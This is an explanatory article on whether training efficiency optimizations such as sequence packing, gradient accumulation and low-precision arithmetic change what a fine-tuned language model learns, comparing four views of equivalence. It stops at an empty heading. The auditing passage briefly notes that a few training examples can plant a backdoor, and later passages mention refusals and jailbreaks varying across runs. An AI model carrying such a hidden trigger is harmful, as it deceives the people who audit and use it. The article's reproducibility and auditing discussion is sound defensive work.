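# When supposedly equivalent training optimizations change what a fine-tuned model learns

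## How a fine-tuning step works and where the efficiency optimizations enter

Fine-tuning continues the training of a language model that has already learned from a large body of general text. A developer collects examples of a desired behavior, such as questions with good answers or harmful requests with refusals, and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model tends to produce text like the examples. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) places this kind of supervised fine-tuning at the start of post-training, the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant.

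Fine-tuning uses a lot of memory on GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic, and developers rarely run it without modification. They put several examples into one sequence, split a batch into pieces, compute with numbers stored in fewer bits, and replace standard routines with faster ones. These are efficiency optimizations, changes that save memory or time and that users expect to leave the trained model the same. If the model does behave differently, the result is behavioral drift, a difference caused by how the computer carried out the training rather than by the data or the intended objective. Going through one training step without any optimizations first makes it easier to see where drift could arise.

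### One training step in its plain form

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. The training program formats each conversation with a chat template, which adds marker tokens where each speaker's turn begins and ends, and converts the result into a row of token numbers. The rows differ in length, so the program fills the shorter ones with a meaningless padding token until all are the same length. The global batch is all the examples that contribute to one update of the model's weights.

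The model then computes, at every position in a row, a probability for each token in the vocabulary as the next one. Tokens exchange information along the way through an operation called attention. For each token the model computes three lists of numbers, a query, a key and a value. It scores the token's query against the keys of the other tokens, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. With query qᵢ, keys kⱼ and lists of length d, the weight that token i gives to token j is

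aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d + Mᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ/√d + Mᵢₗ)

M is the attention mask. Its value is zero if token i can attend to token j, and minus infinity if it can't, which makes the attention weight zero. Language models use a causal mask, which sets M to minus infinity for every later token, because otherwise the model could look up the token it is supposed to predict. A causal mask doesn't block earlier tokens in the same row, even if they belong to a different text.

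Next the program measures how badly the model predicted the examples. For each trained token it takes minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and it averages these numbers:

L = −(1/N) Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Suppose an answer has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The three terms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is their average, 0.77. If the model had given every token a probability of 1, the loss would have been zero. N counts only the tokens that the developer wants the model to learn to produce. Hugging Face maintains widely used open-source training libraries, and the trainer documented in its *SFT Trainer* leaves padding out of the sum. When the data come as prompts with completions, it also leaves out the prompt by default. When N counts the trained tokens in the whole global batch,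 the loss is a token mean, in which every trained token counts equally.

The gradient contains one slope for each weight. The slope is how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. The model outputs a raw score for each possible token and converts these scores to probabilities. The slope of the loss term with respect to the correct token's score is that token's probability minus one. A correct token with probability 0.25 therefore gets an upward push of 0.75 on its score, and one with probability 0.99 gets a push of only 0.01. Starting from the slopes at the output, the program works backwards through the layers to compute the slopes for all the weights. This backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward computation, called activations, and storing them takes a large share of GPU memory.

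An optimizer, which is the rule that turns gradients into new weights and has nothing to do with efficiency optimizations, makes the change. The usual choice is Adam, or its close variant AdamW. For each weight w with gradient g, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square, and then moves the weight:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η·m/(√v + ε)

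(The full rule also corrects m and v for having started at zero, and AdamW can shrink every weight slightly at each step.) Dividing by √v largely cancels the scale of the gradient, so a weight whose gradient keeps pointing the same way moves by about η, the learning rate, whether the gradient is large or small.

Each fine-tuning step changes the weights very little. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) reports a representative run that trained a model with four billion weights on about 61,000 conversations, using 128 examples per update and a learning rate that peaked at 0.00002 and then declined. One pass through the data took 478 updates. Even a weight that moved in the same direction in every update would have changed by only about 0.005. Pretraining uses larger steps. According to Lambert, the peak learning rate for the open model OLMo 2 was 0.0003 in pretraining and 0.00001 in fine-tuning,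 thirty times smaller. Fine-tuning therefore changes a model's behavior through small adjustments to its weights, which is one reason to ask how accurately the computer makes them.

### Where each efficiency optimization enters

Packing places training examples end to end in one row instead of padding each one to the length of the longest. Three examples of 200, 300 and 1,500 tokens fill 2,000 positions when packed and 4,500 when padded, and more than half of the 4,500 hold only padding. Hugging Face's *Padding-free training* explains that with packing, the attention routine needs the boundaries between examples, because otherwise tokens in one example can attend to an unrelated example before it. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports that packing processed data 1.5 times as fast as padding in the supervised fine-tuning of one recent model.

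Gradient accumulation happens between the backward pass and the optimizer update. A GPU that cannot hold the activations of 32 examples at once processes a micro-batch of eight, keeps the gradient, and frees the activations. It repeats this three more times, adding up the gradients, and then the optimizer updates the weights once. Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation* describes the result as the same update that a single batch of 32 would give, which is true only if the program divides the total by the right number of tokens. Researchers rely freely on this equivalence. For example, *PreFT* (2026) treats two examples at a time on one GPU and one at a time on each of two GPUs as the same setting, since both add up to 32 examples after 16 rounds.

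Mixed precision training does most of its arithmetic in a 16-bit format, usually bfloat16, which covers the same range as the standard 32-bit format but keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. Sebastian Raschka calculates that seven billion weights take 28 GB in 32 bits and 14 GB in bfloat16, though the program saves this memory only if it stores the weights themselves in the shorter format. For long training runs, NVIDIA recommends doing the forward and backward passes in bfloat16 but applying the updates to a 32-bit copy called the master weights, because rounding can erase a small change to a 16-bit weight. Adam's two running averages also stay in 32 bits and take another 56 GB for seven billion weights. Some developers also multiply matrices in 8-bit formats, which NVIDIA's *Mixed Precision Training* presents as a way to increase speed on its newer chips.

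Fast kernels replace individual operations. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU, such as a matrix multiplication. The best-known fast kernel, FlashAttention, avoids storing the full table of attention weights. For a row of 2,048 tokens, that table has about four million entries for each of a layer's parallel attention units. As *AVO* (2026) describes, FlashAttention instead goes through the keys in blocks, keeps a running maximum and sum, and rescales its partial result whenever the maximum changes. Other kernels compute the scores for the loss in chunks. With a vocabulary of 151,000 tokens, one row of 2,048 positions produces some 300 million scores, and chunking typically cuts peak memory by about 30 percent, according to Hugging Face's *Reducing Memory Usage*.

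### Seeds and reinforcement learning

Training also involves chance. A program draws its random numbers from a generator that starts from a seed, a number the developer picks, and the same seed yields the same draws. According to *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), the seed affects a fine-tuned model through the order of the training batches and the starting values of any new weights. New weights are mainly a factor in methods such as LoRA, which freeze the original weights and train small added matrices, called adapters, some of which start at random values. The seed spread of a measured quantity is its variation across runs that differ only in their seed, and it can be considerable. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) found a variance of 18.22 in accuracy over five seeds on one standard language task, or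 a standard deviation of more than four percentage points.

Training runs with the same seed can still give different results. According to PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), the documentation for the library these trainers run on, identical seeds do not guarantee identical results across library versions or hardware platforms. Two runs on the same machine can also differ. In FlashAttention's backward pass, many parallel threads add to the same totals in no fixed order, so the last digits vary unless the user switches on a deterministic version. Engineers use the term nondeterminism when the same program, with the same inputs and seed, gives results that differ in their bits.

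So far this section has described supervised fine-tuning, where the training text exists before training begins. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers during training. A person, another model or an automatic check scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers usually generate the answers with one program, built for speed, and compute the gradients with another. Because the model learns from its own answers, a numerical difference can change which examples it sees next as well as what it learns from each one.

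### Four meanings of "equivalent"

People who call two training setups equivalent may be using any of four standards, ranging from strict to loose. Much of the disagreement about efficiency optimizations comes from applying different standards.

The strictest standard of equivalence is identical bits, meaning that both setups end with exactly the same weights. This is hard to achieve because computers round after every addition, so the order of a sum affects its result. For example, bfloat16 can represent only even numbers between 256 and 512, so adding 256 + 1 + 1 from the left gives 256, because each addition rounds back to 256. Adding the two ones first gives 258. (Kernels usually keep their running sums in 32 bits, where the same rounding happens much further down the digits.) In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) distinguish deterministic programs, which repeat their own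 results on one machine, from reproducible ones, which give the same bits on different hardware. They pretrained a reproducible model of 1.6 billion weights by fixing the order of every sum, which slows training somewhat. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes another large model, whose developers aimed for bitwise agreement between pretraining, post-training and text generation. Such projects show that identical bits are possible, but ordinary fine-tuning setups do not attempt this.

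Under a weaker standard, two setups are equivalent if they use the same formula and so would produce the same weights in exact arithmetic, with no rounding. The two ways of adding 256, 1 and 1 meet this standard. Hugging Face claims this kind of equivalence when it describes the chunked loss as the "same math" as the ordinary one. Such a claim is settled by proof rather than measurement, and it can hold under one condition and fail under another. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) gives an example from momentum, an older and simpler optimizer than Adam. One version computes u ← 0.9u + ηg and subtracts u from the weight; the other computes u ← 0.9u + g and subtracts ηu. With a constant learning rate η, they agree at every step. But if the gradient g is always 1 and η drops from 0.1 to 0.01 at the second step, the first version moves the weight by 0.1 at that step and the second moves it by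 0.019.

Two setups can also be called equivalent if they produce the same distribution of trained models across seeds, even though no two runs match. Under this standard, if a developer trained a thousand models with each setup, nobody could tell from the models which setup had produced which group. Two setups with the same formula will often meet this standard, but not always. Random rounding errors may average out over many runs, but an error that always points in the same direction, as when small updates are lost to rounding, shifts all the runs together. The standard is hard to apply because it concerns groups of models, and most developers train only one or a few.

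The loosest standard of equivalence is matching benchmark scores. It is the easiest to check but misses the most differences, because a score is an average over many questions. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on training randomness to point out that two runs differing only in their seed can reach nearly equal accuracy and still disagree on individual questions.

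Two runs can pass one of these tests and fail another. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the random seed. The runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a Greek reasoning benchmark. They share a distribution because they used the same setup, but anyone who compared the first two scores would conclude that something in the training had changed. The first and third runs pass the score test, with a gap of 0.2 points, but they behaved differently. The first omitted the requested final answer line in 10 percent of cases and the third in 3 percent, though all three runs reasoned in Greek. A developer who trained once with packing and once without, and found a seven-point gap, could not tell from those two scores whether packing had caused it.

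## Four views on whether the optimizations are equivalent

Researchers could react to that seven-point gap between a packed and an unpacked run in four ways. They could attribute it to the random seed, or look for a bug if it persisted over many seeds. They could say that packing changed how much each example counts, so the two runs optimized different objectives. They could suspect rounding, and distrust any comparison between runs that aren't bit-for-bit identical. Or they could argue that the score is a poor test of equivalence, because even runs with equal scores might behave differently. Each reaction belongs to a developed position, though few people hold only one.

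### Correct implementations are equivalent

According to the equivalence view, splitting a global batch into micro-batches leaves the update unchanged. The gradient for the batch is a sum over its tokens, divided by a fixed number, and in exact arithmetic, how the terms of a sum are grouped doesn't change the total.

Packing works too, as long as each example goes through the same calculation as it would alone. Krell, Perez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Sequence Packing without Cross-contamination*, worked out the requirements for BERT, an early language model from Google. A mask has to block attention between examples. The position numbers, which tell the model where each token stands, have to restart with each example, so that a pack of two tokens followed by three gets the positions 0, 1, 0, 1, 2. If the loss gives each example equal weight without packing, it has to do the same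 with packing. If the program computed one loss per pack instead, an example alone in its pack would count as much as three examples packed together, and training would move toward a different optimum.

Under these conditions, Krell and colleagues claim mathematical equivalence, which would let developers keep their existing training recipes. However, they note that if a pack holds two examples on average, an update on the same number of packs uses twice as many examples. Halving the number of packs per update corrects this. Developers who want to keep the larger batch can instead square the optimizer's decay rates β₁ and β₂, but Krell and colleagues call the resulting convergence "comparable but not identical."

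Framework developers apply the same reasoning to discrepancies that users report. In 2024, users noticed that gradient accumulation gave a higher loss than training on the full batch, and some blamed rounding. *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), by the fine-tuning software maker Unsloth, traced most of the problem to a wrong denominator in the loss calculation, and the loss curves matched once it was fixed. Hugging Face now specifies which tokens the denominator counts, excluding the first token of each sequence because there is no earlier token to predict it from. *Unveiling the Secret Recipe* (2024) also reports that accumulating gradients on one machine gave results equivalent to spreading the batch over several.

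*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent case with a larger difference. Fixing two bugs in open-source training software raised the average score of the fine-tuned models from 48.3 to 54.0. An independently written program gave 53.8. This is what a supporter of the equivalence view would expect, since the apparent behavioral drift of almost six points came from the bugs and disappeared when they were fixed.

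Low precision requires a different argument for equivalence, because rounding to 16 or 8 bits changes the results of the arithmetic. The argument depends on the rounding errors being small and having no consistent direction, so that their effect is lost in the other randomness of training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives evidence of this kind from pretraining, where the loss with 8-bit arithmetic stayed within 0.25 percent of the loss with bfloat16. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) is more cautious. It notes that DeepSeek had to write custom kernels to achieve this result, and argues that researchers should test rigorously whether each new 8-bit method matches bfloat16, including on less familiar models and settings.

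If this view is right, switching a correct optimization on or off changes behavior no more than a new seed would, and the averages over many seeds match. A consistent shift too large for rounding noise to explain, in a setup that someone had proved equivalent, would count against it. The word "correct" is a problem, because if developers call every discrepancy a bug after the fact, no result can contradict the view. The claim is therefore testable only when a specific fix removes the difference, as happened in the cases above. Even then, the view offers limited reassurance to people who use today's software without checking it. One of the bugs that Limozin and colleagues found and fixed had entered a widely used library in September 2024 and had already weakened the baselines of numerous papers.

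### Every setting is a choice of objective

Supporters of the objective view accept the algebra but say that it leaves open which loss to compute. One can write the loss for a batch as a weighted sum over its examples:

L = Σ_c w_c · (ℓ_c,1 + ℓ_c,2 + … + ℓ_c,n_c)

Here ℓ_c,t is the loss on token t of example c, n_c is the number of trained tokens in that example, and w_c is the weight of each of those tokens. A token mean sets w_c to 1/N for every example, where N is the number of trained tokens in the batch. An example mean sets it to 1/(B·n_c), where B is the number of examples. If a batch consists of a 20-token refusal and a 1,980-token solution to a math problem, the refusal gets 1 percent of the total weight under a token mean and 50 percent under an example mean. Neither mean is a distorted version of the other, and developers who have never considered the choice have still made it,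 usually by accepting a library's default.

*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a team at NVIDIA that deliberately chose how to average the loss. The model became markedly worse at tasks with a long input and a short output when the team fine-tuned it in a single stage. The team switched to two stages, with a token mean in the first to build up reasoning and an example mean in the second to stop long outputs from dominating the loss. The model recovered the lost ability, but the new average may not be the only reason, because the second stage also used longer sequences and added long-context data. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that NVIDIA kept the two-stage procedure for a later model.

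*Tulu 3* (2024) found that models trained with its own software did worse than models trained elsewhere, largely because of an averaging error in a standard library. After comparing several losses, it chose to sum the token losses without dividing, rather than return to a token mean. A sum gives a token the same weight in every update, whereas a token mean gives it half as much weight in an update with 20,000 trained tokens as in one with 10,000.

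*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), which used the same software, defends the sum as a way to keep short examples from having too much influence on the gradient. NVIDIA's team worried that long examples had too much influence. The paper favors fairness between tokens, while NVIDIA's team wanted fairness between conversations, and choosing between these goals is not a question of whether the code is correct.

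The same formula can also be either a bug or a deliberate choice. The faulty version of gradient accumulation computed a mean of means. If every micro-batch holds a single unpacked example, this equals the example mean, which NVIDIA's team adopted on purpose. It was a bug in gradient accumulation because nobody had intended it, and because changing the micro-batch size to save memory also changed the weights.

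Packing raises a similar question about whether to mask attention between examples. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Threshold Filtering Packing for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, object to masking because it prevents earlier examples from helping the model predict later ones, and so wastes a chance to teach it to use context. They leave out the mask and choose which examples to pack together. Their program represents each instruction as a list of numbers, so that similar instructions lie close together, and moves from each example to the nearest unused one. It skips any that are too close to the last few, since the model could copy from a near-duplicate. They therefore treat as part of the training signal what Krell and colleagues treat as contamination. DeepSeek's developers pretrained DeepSeek-V3 without a mask between samples, but *DeepSeek-V4* reports using one.

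Unlike the equivalence view, the objective view predicts changes with a direction. Moving from a token mean to an example mean should strengthen whatever the short answers teach, across seeds, and the effect should grow with the variation in length. If models trained under different averages turned out to be indistinguishable even on data with very uneven lengths, the choice would matter in principle only. (When all examples are equally long, a token mean, an example mean and a mean of means are the same thing.)

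### Only identical bits are dependable

The best-known statement of the exact-bits view is *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an essay that the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. It criticizes the practice of widening a test's permitted error until the test passes, which engineers do when the test fails by a small amount, on the grounds that language models are random anyway. "We reject this defeatism," the essay concludes. A real mistake can be smaller than the permitted error and be mistaken for rounding error. If the bits have to match, any difference is a reason to investigate, and nobody has to justify a threshold.

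Supporters also argue that small differences grow. A language model generates one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. If two candidate tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the output then builds on different text. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes this effect in reasoning models, where an early rounding difference leads to a different chain of thought and sometimes to a different answer.

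That result concerns inference, but it also matters for reinforcement learning, where the model trains on its own text. The program that generates the answers usually rounds differently from the one that computes the gradients. Because of this training-inference mismatch, the model learns from answers that a slightly different model wrote, while the simplest update formulas assume the two models are identical. Thinking Machines Lab's remedy is to make the two programs agree exactly. This requires batch-invariant kernels, whose result for one input does not depend on the rest of the batch.

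Auditing is a separate reason to make training deterministic. Donaghy and colleagues want outsiders to be able to confirm that a published model came from the declared data and recipe. An auditor who replays a training step and gets slightly different weights cannot tell rounding from tampering. This matters because a few training examples are enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior set off by a secret trigger. In their scheme, many auditors replay individual steps and compare the results bit for bit. *DeepSeek-V4* gives a more everyday reason for determinism. When the loss suddenly jumps, developers can repeat the run exactly and look for the numerical cause.

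Several groups now build such systems. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) extended Thinking Machines Lab's approach to SGLang, a popular text-generation program. *Detent* (2026) lists four projects that make training and text generation bit-identical.

Making output exactly repeatable slows text generation. In Thinking Machines Lab's first test, generation took 42 seconds with batch-invariant kernels and 26 without. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) recounts an objection from the LLM-42 project that batch invariance is too strict. It stops kernels from adapting to the batch, and this restriction applies to all users even though only some need exact repetition.

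The more serious problem is that matching bits show that two runs are the same, not that either is correct. A deterministic program that uses the wrong denominator gives the same wrong result every time. The standard is also of little use for mixed precision, because bfloat16 and 32-bit training will essentially never agree bit for bit, and it cannot distinguish a harmless difference from a harmful one. A rough comparison between two frameworks was enough to expose the bugs that Limozin and colleagues fixed, which had a combined effect of nearly six points.

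If the exact-bits view is right, runs that differ only in rounding should produce models that behave measurably differently, and exact agreement should fix problems that looser methods don't. The view would be much weaker if rounding changed models far less than changing the seed does, or if a statistical correction for the training-inference mismatch worked as well as removing it. Thinking Machines Lab's own experiment gives some support to the second possibility, since training with an ordinary correction also went smoothly.

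### Equal scores can hide different models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return any of many settings of a model's weights that score almost equally well on held-out data. Developers judge a trained model by testing it on these data, which are unseen examples from the same source as the training data. Large models usually have many such settings.

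Their simplest illustration is an epidemic. In its early weeks, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β measures how fast the disease spreads and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early data determine only this difference. Suppose the rate is 0.2 per day. Then β = 0.3 with D = 10 fits the data, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2. But the largest share of the population infected at one time is 1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD), which is 30 percent for the first pair and less than 5 percent for the second. The fitting program will return one pair or another depending on where its search starts.

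According to D'Amour and colleagues, the same thing happens with a neural network. The held-out score cannot distinguish between the candidate models, so details that nobody chose for their effect on behavior, such as the seed or the starting values, determine which one training produces. The candidates agree on inputs like the training data but may disagree on others, which users will supply. A good held-out score therefore cannot show that a model will behave as required in use.

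Underspecification differs from flawed data in that only some training runs fail. If the data reward a shortcut, every run learns it and all the models fail in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues therefore test for underspecification by retraining a model many times with changes that shouldn't matter, confirming that the held-out scores are nearly equal, and applying stress tests, which probe a required behavior with specially designed inputs. They then check whether the models vary more on the stress test than on the held-out test, whether held-out scores predict stress-test results, and whether the differences between models are systematic or just noise from a small test.

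They fine-tuned an image classifier 30 times from the same pretrained model. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on the standard test and 1.9 points on images with altered contrast. They also fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The models all scored between 0.87 and 0.90, but the correlation between each model's gender associations for occupations and the actual share of women in those occupations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Some of that spread came from pretraining, because the runs started from five versions of BERT pretrained with different seeds.

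D'Amour and colleagues did not study packing, accumulation or precision, but their argument can be extended to them. An efficiency optimization may be another of the details that decide which model comes out, even if it leaves the score unchanged. This is a reason for suspicion, but it does not imply that packing changes hidden behavior any more than a new seed does. The argument does undercut the common practice of demonstrating equivalence by showing only that two loss curves overlap.

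The underspecification view predicts that models with tied benchmark scores will differ on stress tests. If tied models also refused the same requests and resisted the same jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around refusals), the view would matter much less for language models. Chang, Kuo and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on identically trained models.

### Where the views fit together and where they part

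Many of these claims are compatible. A developer can regard how the loss is averaged as a real choice and still expect the number of micro-batches to make no difference once that choice is made. The Tulu 3 team did roughly that when they treated the averaging error as a bug and then picked a loss by experiment.

The equivalence and underspecification views can also both be true. If packing changes a model no more than a new seed does, but a new seed can change how the model treats unusual inputs, then packing could still change that behavior too.

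Supporters of the exact-bits and underspecification views agree that tiny disturbances can matter. Exact repetition gives a developer the same model every time, but that model is still an arbitrary choice among many with the same score. D'Amour and colleagues instead need runs that differ, because the differences show which behaviors the training doesn't determine. A developer with enough computing power can do both by training with several seeds and making each run repeatable.

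Five points remain in dispute.

1. Does the objective change? For any two setups, algebra can answer this. One writes down the weight of each token and the tokens it can attend to, and compares. What algebra cannot settle is whether a change is a bug to fix or a choice to defend.

2. Do small errors grow? The equivalence view expects them to cancel and the exact-bits view expects them to compound. Both could be right about different kinds of training, since errors have more room to compound in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning, where the text is fixed.

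3. Does the result exceed the seed spread? The equivalence view depends heavily on the answer, which is expensive to get. If scores have a standard deviation of four points across seeds, the difference between two five-run averages still has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and a real shift of two points would usually go unnoticed.

4. Would benchmarks notice? Framework developers tend to offer matching losses or scores as evidence. On the underspecification view these are among the measurements least likely to reveal a difference, because training and model selection push every run toward a good value on them.

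5. Does safety behavior move first? None of the four views implies that it does. The objective view suggests one reason to expect it, since refusals are often short and their weight then depends strongly on the average. Underspecification suggests another, since jailbreaks tend to look unlike the training examples. But a behavior that varies more between setups may also vary more between seeds. A large change in refusals after a developer switches on packing means little until someone has measured how much refusals vary without it.

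## Packing: do examples that share a sequence stay separate?

Whether packing changes the training objective depends on which tokens can attend to each other and which predictions count toward the loss. Packing usually also changes how many examples contribute to each update, and experiments comparing packing with padding often don't separate the two effects.

### What separation requires

When a row holds a five-token example followed by a four-token one, a plain causal mask lets each token attend to itself and every token before it, which makes 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45 pairs. Alone, the five-token example has 15 pairs and the four-token example has 10. In the remaining 20 pairs, a token of the second example attends to a token of the first, which is called cross-sample attention leakage.

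To remove it, the mask has to check which example each token belongs to. If e(i) is the number of the example that contains token i, then

Mᵢⱼ = 0 if j ≤ i and e(i) = e(j), and −∞ otherwise

Engineers call this a block-diagonal mask because the permitted pairs form separate blocks along the diagonal when drawn as a table. It leaves 25 pairs in the example above. The share of pairs that cross a boundary under a causal mask grows quickly with the number of examples packed into one sequence. With ten examples of 200 tokens each, a causal mask permits about two million pairs, and 90 percent of them cross a boundary.

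Counting pairs doesn't show how much attention they receive. If all scores were equal, the first token of the second example would take five sixths of its weighted average from the first example, and the last token would take five ninths. A trained model can learn to give unrelated earlier text much less weight. In the forward pass, information leaks only from earlier examples to later ones, so the first example in a row is unaffected. In the backward pass, though, the loss on the second example sends gradients through the keys and values of the first.

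Restarting the position numbers at each boundary is essential for BERT, which adds a position-specific vector to each token. Many current models instead use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. Position then affects the attention score only through the distance between two tokens, and restarting the count doesn't change that distance within an example. For this reason, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling*, left the positions unchanged when they masked attention in models built like Llama.

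The loss must also exclude the prediction that crosses the boundary between examples. Ordinarily, the program would train the model to predict the first token of the second example from the last token of the first. The two examples provide four and three predictions separately but eight when packed, and the extra one is the prediction across the boundary. Developers who train only on answers avoid this problem, because each new example begins with a prompt, which the loss already excludes. The remaining predictions must also keep the weight they would have had without packing.

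A mask doesn't help with recurrent layers, which never compare pairs of tokens. A recurrent layer carries a running summary of the text, called its state, from one token to the next. In simplified form,

Sₜ = aₜSₜ₋₁ + uₜ

where uₜ is the contribution of token t and aₜ, a number between zero and one, is the fraction of the old state that survives. If that fraction is always 0.9, then 12 percent of the state from the end of one example is still present 20 tokens into the next. The program has to set the state to zero at every boundary. Some models also contain short convolution layers, which mix each token with the few tokens before it, and these layers must stop at the boundary as well.

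### How software keeps the boundaries, and how it loses them

Krell and colleagues applied the block-diagonal mask directly, by computing the full table of attention scores for a row and then blocking the unwanted ones. Variable-length kernels don't compute the full table. The kernel takes a list of the positions where examples begin and end, which is 0, 5, 9 for the nine-token row. It runs ordinary causal attention on the first five tokens and then on the last four, and never computes scores for the 20 pairs of tokens that span the two examples.

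Keeping examples separate usually adds little training time. Ding and colleagues noticed no slowdown when they used FlashAttention 2 to do it. Dong and colleagues, who argue against masking, object that a separate mask for every batch takes memory and can hinder fast kernels. In their own timings, masking made little difference in five of six combinations of model and hardware. In the sixth, it lengthened training from 2.03 to 2.50 hours.

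The greater danger is that the boundaries between examples never reach the layers that need them. The program then treats the row as one long text. It may not report an error, and the loss still falls, so the developer may never notice.

Some software infers the boundaries from the position numbers, treating each restart as the start of a new example. This works only if the model accepts position numbers as input. IBM Research's *Improving Hugging Face training efficiency through packing with flash attention* listed 14 models that did so when the method was new. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the library keeps the method because other programs depend on it, but it checks for restarts only when a batch consists of a single row. Hugging Face recommends computing the boundaries in advance and passing them explicitly. The *TRL documentation* for Hugging Face's post-training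 library warns of "batch contamination issues" when users join examples into one row without FlashAttention 2 or 3.

Newer model designs can also lose the boundaries between packed examples. Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 combine standard attention with linear attention, a kind of recurrent layer. Hugging Face warns that these models ignore boundaries inferred from position numbers, as do models based on convolutions. According to the documentation for Twinkle, another training toolkit, the original code for Qwen3.5's linear attention doesn't reset the state between packed examples. Twinkle patches the code to pass the boundaries to those layers. A developer who moved a working recipe from an older model to Qwen3.5 could therefore introduce leakage without changing any packing settings.

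A simple test for leakage is to change a token in the first example and check whether the model's probabilities in the second example change. If the examples are separate, the probabilities stay the same.

### Fewer updates, even with perfect separation

Suppose a developer has 10,000 examples, uses 64 rows per update, and can fit ten examples into a packed row. One pass through the data takes about 156 updates without packing but only about 16 with it, because each update then covers 640 examples. Even if every example stays separate from its neighbors, the optimizer changes the weights only a tenth as often.

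Adam doesn't compensate for this, because each update moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most, however many examples it covers. With a constant learning rate of 0.00002, a weight that always moved in the same direction would travel about 0.003 in 156 updates and 0.0003 in 16. Each of the 16 updates uses a more accurate gradient, though, because averaging over ten times as many examples cuts the random variation by a factor of about three. Also, if the learning rate is set to rise over the first 100 updates, a run of 16 never reaches the intended peak.

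*Packing Analysis* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared padding with packing when fine-tuning Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion weights on four datasets of 69,000 to 1.2 million conversations. On the smallest dataset, the 8-billion-weight model received 1,964 updates with padding and 492 with the tightest packing. On the largest, the count fell from 33,064 to 5,104. The 2024 version of the paper lists the same learning rate and number of rows per update for both methods. The experiment therefore shows the effect of simply switching packing on, but it can't separate the effect of sharing a row from the effect of fewer updates.

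The tightest packing used fewer updates than padding but had a higher average score over six benchmarks in all eight combinations of model and dataset, by between 0.75 and 4.42 points. The largest gain came from the 70-billion-parameter model on the smallest dataset, where its instruction-following score rose from 51.8 to 64.3. Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to the greater variety of contexts in packed rows. But the padded 70-billion model had scored below the padded 8-billion model on the instruction-following test, 51.8 against 56.0, which suggests that something was wrong with the padded run. It may have received too many updates for its learning rate, in which case packing would have helped by reducing them.

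Developers can keep the number of updates roughly constant by putting fewer packed rows in each update. In the example above, six rows of ten examples give 60 examples per update and 167 updates per pass. Krell and colleagues tested this correction in BERT's pretraining, and the learning curves for packed and unpacked training almost coincided. When they kept the larger batch, the model learned more slowly at first, and raising the learning rate made matters worse.

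Wang and colleagues had similar trouble with the learning rate, which is commonly raised in proportion to the batch size. In their tests of instruction following, this rule worked with padding but not with packing. They attribute this to the varying number of conversations in a packed row, since doubling the rows doesn't exactly double the conversations.

Padding-free batching avoids the problem. It samples the examples for a batch in the usual way and only then joins them into one row, according to the *TRL documentation*. The number of examples per update and the number of updates are therefore the same as with padding.

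As of mid-2026, packing is off by default in Hugging Face's trainer for supervised fine-tuning. If the user turns it on, the default method fits whole examples into rows as tightly as it can and processes them without padding, which requires FlashAttention 2 or 3. The defaults are eight rows per GPU and 1,024 tokens per row. If examples average 200 tokens, packing puts about five times as many examples in each update unless the user lowers the number of rows.

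Users also have to enable packing in NeMo, NVIDIA's training software. NVIDIA's *Packed Sequences* suggests starting with rows of 8,192 tokens and keeping the number of token positions per update equal when comparing row lengths. For instance, 32 rows of 2,048 tokens and eight rows of 8,192 both provide 65,536 positions. NVIDIA advises users to check the loss and stability again after changing the row length, because different examples will then share a row and the program may cut long examples at different points. It also says that some model families don't support packing. The documentation for torchtune, PyTorch's fine-tuning library, says that the library handles masks and positions automatically when packing is on.

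Packing can also cause differences by splitting an example across rows, which no mask can fix. Hugging Face's trainer has a "wrapped" option that joins the examples and cuts wherever a row fills up, so an answer can end up in a different row from its question. If the answer is a refusal, the model trains on it without the request that was refused.

Ding and colleagues tested a pretraining method that splits only documents too long for one row. It needs 0.0024 percent more rows than cutting documents freely. On one programming test, the share of generated programs that used an undefined name fell from 5.1 to 2.4 percent with this method. In that comparison they also added a mask between documents, so the improvement can't be attributed to reduced cutting alone.

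### What masking changed in experiments

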